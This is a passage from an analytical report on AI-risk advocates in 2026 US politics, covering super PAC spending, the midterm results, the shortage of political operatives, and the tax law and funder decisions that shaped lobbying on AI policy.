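Bores's defeat was less surprising than these accounts make it seem. In April, Neyman estimated that he had about a 30% chance of winning, in line with the betting markets, and he faced a rival backed by the local party and a billionaire. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that Leading the Future's attacks worked, and somewhat better evidence that spending in a candidate's favor has limits. After the Oregon race, Daniel Eth had argued that a candidate with a political record might have won with Flynn's funding. Bores had such a record and more outside money than Flynn, and he also finished second. But his main opponent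 was far better funded than Andrea Salinas had been, and Bores might have done worse without the $19 million in support.

The primary seems to have discouraged the industry too. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, by Sledge's count, but became much more cautious in the autumn. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI employees revolted, according to Curi. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future may have hoped to frighten Congress into silence, but it was spending much less on doing so by the general election.

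Its early threats had also brought new donors to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because he feared candidates would stay silent about AI if a rich and ruthless group might attack them. He gave to both Democrats and Republicans.

### Why the totals differ

Published figures for AI money in 2026 range from about $48 million to more than $180 million. Most are compatible because they measure different things.

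| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, whether spent or not |
| $79 million | Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* | Spending by AI super PACs of every faction on 68 House and Senate seats |
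| $72.3 million | Gage | Independent expenditures that AI super PACs of every faction reported by 6 November |
| $63 million | Public First | Its own count |
| $48 million | Curi | Spending by safety groups and individual donors up to October, including gifts to candidates |

The two totals for super PACs probably differ because their trackers classify the smaller groups differently. Curi's total includes hard money, so it is higher than the $44.4 million that safety and populist super PACs had reported by November, even though it stops a month earlier.

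Public First's $63 million is harder to match with the filings. It is $18.6 million more than all the safety and populist super PACs together had reported as independent expenditures. Those reports were missing some late spending, since the final ones were not due until 3 December, but the difference is too large for Public First's figure to include only super PAC election advertising. The rest is most likely spending by its nonprofit, which can run issue ads, commission polls and lobby without reporting this as support for a candidate. The filings are therefore a better basis for comparing the two sides' election spending, while Public First's figure is closer to the cost of its whole political operation.

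### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They had taken at least seven Republican Senate seats by the next morning, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), and they eventually gained more than 40 House seats.

The table leaves out safe seats, except Wiener's.

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
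| Public First, supporting Democrats | Bob Brooks, Brian Poindexter, Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener | All four won |
| Public First, supporting Republicans | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Alex Mealer, Pete Ricketts, Scott Singer | Only Ricketts won |
| Leading the Future, supporting Republicans | Laurie Buckhout, Aaron Flint, Darline Graham | All three lost |
| Leading the Future, supporting a Democrat | Jared Moskowitz | Won |
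| Guardrails Alliance, opposing four Republicans and one Democrat | Buckhout, Jay Feely, Flint, Jon Husted; Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together, opposing Republicans | Tom Barrett, Rob Bresnahan, Juan Ciscomani, Husted, Roger Marshall, Derrick Van Orden | All six lost |

The industry spent more on Graham's Senate race in South Carolina than on any other close general election. Leading the Future spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million supporting her, depending on the count, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the roughly $10 million the group spent in the general election went to safe seats. Another pro-industry group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

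In one Florida district, the two largest networks backed opposing candidates. Public First supported Singer, the Republican, and Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, one of the Democrats Bankman-Fried's PAC had helped in 2022. Moskowitz won re-election, a small example of how a group's past support for a candidate guarantees little.

### Separating the money from the national swing

A group can easily build an impressive record by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this with Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's early victories have the same weakness. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in Texas primaries, and both won outright with more than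 half the vote. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that neither race had ever been close.

Competitive races are a fairer test, but few figures for them separate AI money from other spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts twelve such races with results by the morning after the election, and the side that crypto and AI groups supported lost nine of them. Crypto groups' $64 million in Ohio made up most of the money spent on the losing side, and the count combines Public First and Leading the Future, which had different goals.

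Excluding safe seats, Gage and White name 21 races in which an AI group took a side and a Republican faced an opponent from outside the party. Republicans lost 20 of them, whether Public First or Leading the Future supported the Republican or the populists attacked the Republican. The exception was Ricketts in Nebraska, who faced an independent rather than a Democrat. The candidates' parties were therefore enough to predict almost every result, without knowing what the AI groups had spent.

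Public First's split result is therefore weak evidence about its choice of candidates. Outside Wiener's safe seat, its candidates won four of eight races, with wins for all three Democrats and one of the five Republicans. The money could have changed the margins, but the results do not suggest that it changed who won. They also do not show that supporting AI regulation hurt the Republicans, since those who opposed it lost as well.

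The populists' perfect record is also weaker than it looks. Their eleven targets were only ten people, because both groups opposed Husted, and nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for the party. The other, Gomez, was a sitting Democrat from Los Angeles, so a swing towards his party cannot explain his defeat. Guardrails may have made a difference there, though one race can't show how much. Some Democrats had warned that attacks on their party's candidates could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

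Anger about AI probably also contributed to the national swing toward the Democrats. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day. But larger shares of voters named other concerns, including government corruption and the cost of living. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) concluded that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear, even though they had an incentive to claim a larger effect. If voters were already angry about AI before they saw any super PAC's ads, their anger is not evidence that the ads worked.

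Primaries avoid the problem of the national swing, because all the candidates usually belong to one party. Primaries also received most of the money. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of what the two largest networks had spent directly on races had gone to contested general elections. Public First spent $960,000 helping Marques win the Republican nomination in Alabama, and Larsen's group spent $977,000 helping Rutinel win the Democratic one in Colorado. Rutinel went on to unseat a Republican congressman, so the spending on his primary may have brought the advocates their best return. But a win alone doesn't show that the money was necessary, and the advocates lost the primary on which they spent by far the most.

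### Wiener's victory

Wiener announced his campaign for Nancy Pelosi's open San Francisco seat two days after Bores announced his. Neyman considered Wiener's campaign the next-best political donation after Bores's. California's top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party, so Neyman expected Wiener to face a serious opponent in both elections and advised donors to give him the full $7,000 at once. By the spring, Coefficient Giving staff had contributed $71,380 to Wiener, in addition to the Anthropic employees' donations. Public First also supported him.

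Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state senate since 2016 and was well known there for his work on housing, so AI money probably didn't decide this race. The national swing didn't either, since the city was going to elect a Democrat in any year. Bores had a similar record on AI and many of the same donors, but he had a smaller political base and faced tougher competition. The comparison suggests that hard money does the most good when it helps a candidate who could already win.

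Wiener's seat is still the advocates' clearest gain of 2026, and members from safe districts often stay long enough to gain seniority. Public First's attempt to build support in both parties was much less successful, since four of the five Republicans it backed in these races will not be in Congress. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

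## The explanation from people: too many researchers, too few political operatives

By the end of 2026, AI-risk advocates had won laws in California and New York but none from Congress. A popular explanation inside the movement is that it employs too many people who study policy and too few who can get it passed. It recruits mainly from technical and academic fields, where a good argument can succeed on its merits. Politics depends more on long relationships, a sense of what a particular office needs, and persistence after a refusal. As a result, the movement's organisations write good papers that change few votes.

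Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025, made the fullest version of this argument that spring. He wrote that an engineer who finds a cheap way to make AI more reliable barely needs to promote it, because companies already want reliable products. But a rule that costs those companies money has powerful opponents, so somebody has to fight for it. He described the value of policy work as roughly the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind them, which means better ideas add almost nothing when there is almost no advocacy.

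Even a proposal without opponents has to compete for attention. Green-Lowe imagined a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year and divides them evenly among six policy areas, with 20 topics in each area and 25 proposals on each topic, which leaves one hour a year per proposal. The figures are only illustrative. No aide divides time so evenly, but the unevenness strengthens his case because people the aide already knows will get more than their share. He also found that many offices lacked basic information. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked him for something that explained what a data centre is.

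### Where the movement's people come from

Research is the most common career plan among effective altruists. In the 2024 survey of the movement, which 2,078 people answered, 18.5% named it as their main way of having an impact, ahead of earning money to donate (15%). Among the most engaged respondents, the share was 22.1%. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

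Rationalists are even more technical. In a 2023 census of LessWrong readers, 56% of those who gave a profession worked or studied in computing, including AI. Nine people, fewer than 2%, were in law.

Both communities also have few conservatives. Only 4.5% of the effective altruists placed themselves on the right, and ten LessWrong respondents chose the label "conservative". The few on the right may be more likely to leave. Of 79 right-leaning people who took the EA survey in 2022, 85% did not reappear in the 2024 data, compared with 75% of those on the left. This is weak evidence, because the right-leaning group is small and people skip surveys for many reasons. Still, a movement that wants access to Republican offices has few members who could easily work in one.

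The surveys have limits as evidence about Washington. Both were voluntary and international, and only half of the LessWrong respondents lived in the United States. Neither singled out people who work on AI policy. Among the most engaged effective altruists, 12.8% planned careers in government and policy, surely a far larger share than in the general population. The movement has plenty of people who would like to advise a government, but it may have fewer who enjoy campaigning for votes.

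### Counting researchers and advocates

In May 2025 Green-Lowe tried to measure the imbalance. He went through the websites of organisations working on AI governance (the rules for building and using AI) and sorted their US staff by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation mostly did. He arrived at 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

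These totals look more precise than they are. Green-Lowe made the list in a few hours, relied on what he called "a snap judgment" about who worked on AI governance, and did not publish the names, partly because some organisations prefer not to be known for AI safety. He was also raising money for a lobbying group, which gave him an interest in showing that advocates were scarce. But some of his choices lowered the ratio.

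| Version of the count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's original | 3.6 |
| Adding his own group's ten staff, all as advocates | 3.1 |
| Assuming researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, half as effectively as professionals | 2.8 |
| Adding the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as researchers | 4.0 |
| Adding 64 researchers at three British groups | 4.8 |

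He also left out government employees, because they are not supposed to lobby. That excludes much of the movement's spending on people in Washington. Researchers outnumber advocates in every version of the count, but the ratio would fall to about 1.5 if all of the 80 or so fellows that the Horizon Institute had placed by early 2026 counted as advocates. Including them all would overcount advocates, since hosts decide what fellows work on and some fellows were at think tanks.

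Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but a crew of two would do better if both put up walls. By the same logic, a paper that discusses policy in general terms helps the people who assess proposals, who help the people who draft bills, who help the lobbyists. With so few lobbyists, most of the benefit is lost.

The comparison with a survey is inexact, because a survey serves a single building site, while advocates in many states can use the same research for years. Green-Lowe also gave no ratio for climate, health or any other policy field, so his count cannot show that 3.6 is unusual. The count predates Public First and the spending of 2026, so it leaves out the movement's largest investment in politics.

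### Ideas that nobody drafted

Green-Lowe's list of neglected proposals is better evidence than his ratio. He named eleven "orphaned" ideas that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had fully worked out and taken to the people who could adopt them.

| Idea | Work already done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies promise to share extreme profits with the world | A 2020 paper with a sliding scale of payments | Wording for a company's charter, and a request to any company |
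| The government promises not to prosecute companies for agreeing on safety standards | A 2021 proposal | A letter for the Justice Department to sign |
| AI developers must carry insurance | Papers on how insurance would reward caution | The amount of cover, the exclusions and a price |
| The United States and China set up a hotline for AI emergencies | A 2024 proposal | Who would answer it, and with what authority |
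| The government tracks large clusters of AI chips | A 2023 paper on how often to inspect them | The inspectors, the penalties and the cost |

The list relies on one person's knowledge, and Green-Lowe asked readers to correct it. Some of the ideas had already appeared in bills. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced one to make exported AI chips report their location, and California's SB 1047 would have changed the state's liability law.

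The list did not include transparency rules, and when a reader asked about them, Green-Lowe replied that several bills in Congress already covered them. California and New York later required transparency, which fits his theory that ideas become law when somebody drafts and promotes them. But advocates may have concentrated on transparency because legislators were already willing to accept it.

Writing a bill can also teach its authors things that writing a paper would not. The Center for AI Policy published a bill that *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* introduced in 2024 as "a concrete actual model bill". Congressional offices kept asking which department would run the new regulator that the bill proposed. The centre's staff talked to employees of the standards agency NIST, learned that NIST did not regulate companies and did not want to, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need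 a new office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same arrangement that December.

One reader of the list thought a healthy movement should propose many more policies than it drafts, because a few are far better than the rest and some would do harm. The reader considered only four of the eleven clearly good. Green-Lowe accepted having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but he objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas as on drafting, because coming up with an idea should be quick and drafting it is slow.

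### Insularity

The cultural version of the argument is that the movement puts off the people it most needs. In a 2024 survey about their community's mistakes, 17 prominent AI safety experts complained mainly of overly theoretical argument and "being too insular". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* revisited these answers in April 2026. One of the 17, Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, warned that outsiders could not easily tell the field's good intentions from a deliberate attempt to gain power, since both often lead to the same behaviour. The sample is small, but these insiders had little reason to exaggerate this fault.

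Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for makers of online videos about AI, told Transformer that people in the field rarely try anything without firm proof that it will work. Organisers usually have to act without such proof. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, criticised a tendency towards "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will write AI laws regardless, and that those laws will reflect whichever groups take part. The field also recruits few women, particularly for technical jobs, although a 2025 report by Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

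The best-known outsider who did join is an ambiguous case. John Sherman, a television and video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, but Transformer reported that it parted with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had spread of him telling podcast listeners that the right response to AI companies' race was to go to their offices and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies' work down.

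Sherman thinks the field is too reluctant to talk about what worries ordinary people, such as their jobs and their children. But almost any advocacy group would have dismissed a spokesman over that remark, so his departure is weak evidence about whether the field welcomes outsiders. It does suggest that a group with little experience of public campaigning may not know how to vet a campaigner.

Some insiders defend keeping the field somewhat separate from the wider public. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between people close to AI and everyone else, and that he had no solution to it. He considers experts' credibility one of the field's best assets and fears that a badly run popular movement would waste it.

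Others say the charge is out of date. One reader, replying to an earlier Transformer article on the subject that was mainly about research, pointed out that AI safety programmes once recruited largely among rationalists and effective altruists but now look well beyond them. The training organisation BlueDot Impact, for example, advertises on LinkedIn. Another reader doubted that the criticism applied much to people working on governance. But a lawyer who replied saw the same problem as Green-Lowe, and feared that researchers were spending years on their part of an issue and assuming that somebody else would turn their work into law.

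### Arnold's plan for an honest political bloc

Many rationalists also distrust acting as a group. A campaign needs a lot of people to support one candidate at the same time and to keep some of their doubts to themselves, and the community has spent years training itself to do the opposite. Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, tried to find a way round this in late 2025 in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*

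Arnold had been uneasy about donating to Carrick Flynn. He gave $7,000 to Alex Bores confidently because he thought Bores's record of passing a law justified it. He wanted a bloc that could repeatedly raise money on that scale without becoming dishonest.

The main danger he saw was what he called mutual reputation alliances, in which people recommend one another and keep quiet about each other's faults. Members of such an alliance know the most about whether a politician keeps promises, and they have the most to lose by telling anyone. Powerful people can also punish critics, and a bloc with money to give attracts people who will say whatever donors want to hear. His proposed safeguards were:

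- Individual watchdogs would research candidates. They would share their findings privately while a campaign needed secrecy and publish them afterwards, so that others could check their judgement.
- The watchdogs would not belong to one organisation, where each might feel pressure to protect the others' reputations. They also would not be the people rallying donors, because enthusiasm makes it harder to evaluate a candidate fairly.
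- They would give the most weight to evidence that is costly to fake, such as a politically expensive stand on principle or a useful bill that passed. A public promise would count for less, and a private assurance for least.
- Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, would estimate whether a candidate would keep particular promises.
- Some watchdogs would monitor the bloc itself, and donors would have to be willing to stop giving when a warning was sound.

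LessWrong would remain a place for evaluating candidates rather than a campaign headquarters.

One commenter asked who would watch the watchdogs, and argued that no system of checks can replace shared values and some trust in experts. Arnold answered that anybody could become a watchdog and that readers would spot-check the published work, which only had to be good enough to make much larger donations worthwhile. Another commenter doubted that breaking a public promise hurts a politician much. Arnold partly agreed, and said the bloc would need to measure how much each kind of signal was worth. A reader from New Zealand thought a small party there had failed because good reasoning gives voters little to identify with. Arnold, however, expected the bloc to support ordinary Democrats and Republicans, and was not proposing a party. He admitted that he had no full answer to the threat of libel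 suits.

Timing is a more serious problem. Early donations do the most good, so donors have to decide while the watchdogs' findings are still private. Those outside the private mailing lists would learn of a candidate's faults only after they had given. The plan would also do little about the shortage of operatives. It might have helped donors judge Flynn more accurately, but it would not have given him local allies or taught anyone to count votes in a committee.

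### Experienced hires and the case for research first

Since Green-Lowe's count, the movement has put two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, in charge of Public First's partisan arms, and Horizon has kept training technical people for government. These are real changes, but a fellowship in a Senate office teaches someone how to advise a senator rather than how to pressure one.

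Another reply is that research had to come first. Ten years ago hardly anyone could have said what a law on catastrophic AI risk should require. Failed research usually wastes only money and time, while clumsy lobbying can turn a subject into a partisan fight. Research also preceded several of the advocates' successes. RAND made its six recommendations before Biden's executive order included them, and an expert panel's report led to SB 53. But a governor had asked for that report, and Scott Wiener was ready to turn it into a bill. The need for research therefore explains the early years better than 2025, when ideas up to five years old had still not been adopted.

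The Center for AI Policy's own record is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the theory. It hired former congressional aides, drafted a bill and held 406 meetings, much as Green-Lowe recommends, and no law resulted. His supporters can fairly say that the center was a weak test because it had only ten people and was at full strength for only a few months. Public First, with far more money and more experienced leaders, still lost the Bores primary and most of the competitive races in which it backed Republicans, though even skilled operatives can do little against a national swing.

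The state laws support the theory better. Wiener and Bores were legislators who knew their colleagues and could judge which provisions to give up. The AI-risk groups supplied ideas and helped with drafting, and in each case an experienced politician did much of the remaining work. But it is also easier to pass a bill in a state legislature than in Congress, so political skill may explain only part of their success.

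### How to tell whether hiring changed results

Counting meetings, press mentions and new staff doesn't show whether a group has influence, and a law that passes after the group hires a lobbyist might have passed anyway. Comparing similar offices would give better evidence. Horizon fellows and their hosts choose each other, so some congressional offices probably seek a fellow and don't get one. If the offices that got fellows later sponsored more AI bills than those that sought one and didn't, and both groups had shown similar interest in AI beforehand, the fellows would be a likely cause. A funder could run a similar test in the states by paying for experienced lobbyists in some capitals a year before others.

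A useful record of one group's lobbying would list each office's position before the first meeting, what the group asked for, and what the office then did. Green-Lowe did not name the three offices that accepted his group's edits, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts. Lobbyists have good reason not to name offices, because an aide who appears on a public list of successes may not take the next call. An outside evaluator could examine the records in confidence and publish only the totals, including the number of offices that did not change position.

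## The explanation from money: few donors, legal limits and cautious grantmakers

The movement may be short of political operatives because of how it is funded. Most of the money for work on AI risk has come from a few donors, and American tax law makes it cheaper and simpler for them to fund research than lobbying. The staff who chose the grants were mostly researchers. If funding is the main problem, hiring better lobbyists would not have helped much, because nobody would have kept paying them.

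### What a charity may spend on lobbying

Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity but not to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity in 2026. New rules exclude the first 0.5% of income, here $25,000, from the deduction. Deducting the remaining $975,000 saves the donor up to 35% of it in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs as little as $658,750. At the same cost to the donor, a 501(c)(4) lobbying group would receive only $658,750. State taxes and gifts of shares change these figures.

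A private foundation may support a 501(c)(4) only for nonpartisan work, and must follow special rules for monitoring how the group uses the money. Many company matching schemes exclude 501(c)(4)s, as do many donor-advised funds, which hold money that people have set aside for charity.

Charities can do some lobbying of their own. Most can choose a formula in section 501(h) of the tax code, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out. A charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its work may use $225,000 for lobbying, plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million. For a charity with a $5 million budget, the sum is:

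- $5 million − $1.5 million = $3.5 million
- 5% of $3.5 million = $175,000
- $225,000 + $175,000 = $400,000

The charity may spend only a quarter of this $400,000 limit, or $100,000, on asking the public to press legislators, according to MultiState. If it spent $500,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $100,000. It could lose its tax exemption if it lobbied too much over a four-year period.

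| Charity's yearly spending | Lobbying allowed | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1.6 million | $230,000 | 14% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 6% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

The formula is therefore strictest for large research institutes, and smaller charities can lobby more than their reputation suggests. The $5 million charity could spend almost as much on lobbying in one year as the Center for AI Policy reported between late 2023 and early 2025.

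The law also doesn't stop a determined funder from supporting a 501(c)(4). Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in August 2024. But in 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. Tax law partly explains that figure, but funders could have paid for much more lobbying than they did.

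### Why a candidate's money goes further

Election law has a similar effect on campaign donors, because rich people can give least of the most useful kind of money, direct contributions to candidates. For 45 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, broadcasters may charge a candidate no more than their lowest price for the same class and length of advertisement. The law firm Wiley quotes the rule in *Supreme Court Decision Renews Focus on Political Advertising and Lowest Unit Charge* (2026). Super PACs have no right to that price.

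Super PACs can pay far more than candidates for airtime. In September 2022, a Republican super PAC paid a Denver station $75,000 for an advertisement during a football game. Senator Michael Bennet, whom it was attacking, paid $30,000 for a 30-second spot in the same game, according to contracts reviewed by The Colorado Sun. Not every campaign gets such a low price, and another candidate paid $60,000. The New Republic estimated that super PACs might pay two or three times the candidates' rate in crowded markets, so they might need $60 million to buy the airtime a campaign gets for $30 million.

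Two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 gave political parties some of the same advantages. In June the Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. In September it let regulators extend the discount to advertisements that parties and joint fundraising committees buy in coordination with candidates, according to Law360's *Justices Let FCC's New Campaign Ad Rates Take Effect*. Super PACs may not coordinate with candidates, so neither decision gave them new rights. Republican lawyers argued that stations could still choose to offer outside groups the lower price, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

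The discount covers only broadcast advertising, so it matters less in a place like Manhattan, where television is so expensive that a House campaign may do better with other advertising. But hard money has other advantages. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman guessed that a dollar of super PAC spending was worth about a quarter of an early dollar given to the campaign, partly because early gifts help a candidate win endorsements.

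By that rough ratio, the $19 million that outside groups spent supporting Bores was worth about $4.75 million in early donations. Raising that much for the primary would have taken about 1,360 people each giving the $3,500 limit. A movement with a few very rich donors can fund a super PAC much more easily than it can find that many donors.

### Donors who want government jobs

Many of the people who might give hard money also hope to work in government, and anyone can look up their donations. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a guide from October 2025, tried to work out when this should stop them from giving. Administrations openly screen their roughly 4,000 political appointees for loyalty, and one person reportedly lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. Screening the 2.4 million civil servants by their donations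 is illegal, and the guide gave no example of anyone losing one of those jobs over a small gift. Still, it estimated that giving Democrats more than $10,000 made a civil service job about 20% harder to get under Trump.

The guide advised most technical researchers to give. It said people seriously considering a policy career under Republicans should generally give nothing, or give only to Republicans if they would otherwise donate at least $10,000 over two years. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* warned that some people had already ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs with gifts of less than $10. Neyman likewise thought donating to Bores was probably right for most technical researchers but a close call for those working on AI governance.

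One of Neyman's readers thought these fears were greatly exaggerated, and pointed out that JD Vance had called Trump an idiot before becoming his vice president. Another replied that people working in government believed the administration was illegally checking whether applicants had supported Democrats. Vance's career is a poor guide to how an unknown applicant would fare, because he was a senator whom Trump wanted as a running mate.

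Nobody knows how much money the movement loses this way, because people who decide not to give leave no record. Anthropic's employees had still given federal candidates more than $880,000 by March 2026. Losing informed donors may matter more than losing the money. People who work on policy can best judge which politicians are serious about AI, but they also have the strongest reasons not to donate.

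### When a large donor changes course

FTX's collapse in November 2022 cut off one of the movement's two largest sources of money and made AI-risk groups more dependent on the other, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures. The foundation made most of its grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Moskovitz later said on the EA Forum that he had felt the funding base was widening when FTX appeared, and that he became fixated on the narrow funding base again after FTX collapsed.

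In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several small fields, which received less than 5% of its yearly giving, and would not enter new ones by default. Moskovitz explained that every cause took up his attention and invited criticism, as well as costing money. For example, he worried about retribution for his national political work, though he thought that work was worth it. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, apologised to the affected groups and acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

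Some attempts to find other donors depended on the same funder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, started a grant programme to attract new philanthropists. He said he stopped working on it largely because Open Philanthropy cut its support. Another forum user questioned why Open Philanthropy should have paid, since the programme already had a wealthy backer, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz told Habryka he regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

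Good Ventures' preferences also affected access to Republicans on AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance, posts on the forum as lukeprog. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he confirmed soon after Trump's re-election that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors instead, and that millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars were available for it. His team had searched for years and found few proposals good enough to support.

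Habryka was unconvinced. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and argued that its reluctance discouraged people from founding conservative groups. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong, especially for AI governance, and Habryka accepted that the share might be much lower in that field. They were partly arguing about whether conservative work received little money because there were few good proposals, or whether there were few good proposals because founders expected to be turned down.

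By October 2025 Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, was willing to consider funding a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Republicans had by then controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress for more than eight months. During that time they tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Good Ventures was unwilling to fund some of the work aimed at reaching them.

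A donor's refusal can also end an organisation quickly. When Green-Lowe appealed for money in May 2025, he warned that the Center for AI Policy would have to close within 30 days, and that closing would damage relationships with Congress that later advocates would need. The centre had applied to several funders, but they knew many of the same people and heard the same opinions. Green-Lowe thought they had all given too much weight to one person's loss of interest in the group. A forum user instead advised readers to be wary of a political group that so many informed funders had rejected, unless they understood the funders' reasons and disagreed with them. Both reactions are reasonable, which is why an unpopular group in a small field has so few other funders to approach.

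### Who judged the political projects

Green-Lowe also accused the grantmakers of knowing too little about politics to judge the centre. In 2025 he read the public biographies of staff who seemed to work on AI safety at five funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview. He counted people as political experts if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years and their work had included trying to persuade others to adopt a position. He did not count research at a Washington think tank.

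He found one clear political expert, five borderline cases whom he counted as half an expert each, and ten people with minor experience whom he counted as 15% each, for a total of five. He counted the equivalent of 19 academic researchers, or 3.8 for every political expert. He compared this with his estimate of about three researchers for every advocate working on US AI governance.

Green-Lowe inferred that researchers fund people like themselves because they find research easier to understand and are often friends with the people who do it. He accepted that the funders consulted outsiders, but said many were new to Washington, such as first-time congressional fellows. A grantmaker could ignore their advice without explaining why, while overruling a manager might harm the grantmaker's career. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to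 fund the centre.

The similarity between the two ratios does not prove that one caused the other. Funders and research groups recruit from the same communities, so both would have many researchers even if the funders were fair. The count also included jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. Green-Lowe had just lost his organisation because of these decisions, so he had a personal stake in the conclusion.

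He sent a draft to all five funders a week before publishing it. Several corrected mistakes, but he said none answered his main points. One grant manager objected that public complaints would make it harder to recruit the political experts he wanted. The funders did not publish their reasons for rejecting the centre, so outsiders can only compare possible reasons.

The centre's record gave funders some reason to doubt it. The former employee who estimated advocacy's share of the money wrote that the centre had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders told the employee that such problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the centre more than once, so at least one of the five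 was willing to pay for lobbying.

Muehlhauser had offered a more general defence in his 2024 post, before the centre ran out of money. Open Philanthropy turned down most proposals, he wrote, often because another donor was a better fit. It was so unsure how AI might cause a catastrophe, and what would prevent one, that it spent most of its AI money on training people and basic research. He also wrote that most guesses about why it rejected proposals were wrong. One forum user had assumed that it would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy to fund AI Safety Camp, a research training programme with a leader involved in protests, but the employee responsible for that area answered that the protests had played no part in the decision.

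Funders could also point to cases in which research changed the law. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes how Ash Carter, later defence secretary, and several colleagues studied what might happen to nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke apart. The head of a foundation arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the senators' bill, which provided hundreds of millions of dollars to dismantle weapons. But the case also supports Green-Lowe's argument, because this research had the help of a foundation head, two powerful senators and a researcher who worked on the bill, while the AI ideas that Green-Lowe called orphaned had no such help.

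The charge of inexperience is therefore plausible, but the centre's closure is weak evidence for it, because experienced grantmakers might also have rejected a young group with staffing problems. The more serious criticism is that there was no published standard for judging lobbying, so applicants could not learn from a refusal and donors could not tell a careful judgement from a rumour.

### Leicht's argument about new fortunes

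By 2026 a shortage of money was no longer the only worry. Leicht's essay *The Flood*, which appeared after Bores lost his primary, predicted that employees of AI companies would soon become very rich as their companies went public. Many would want to spend money on AI policy, but would find only a few groups in Washington with the staff and reputation to use it. These groups would grow, and their success would attract still more money.

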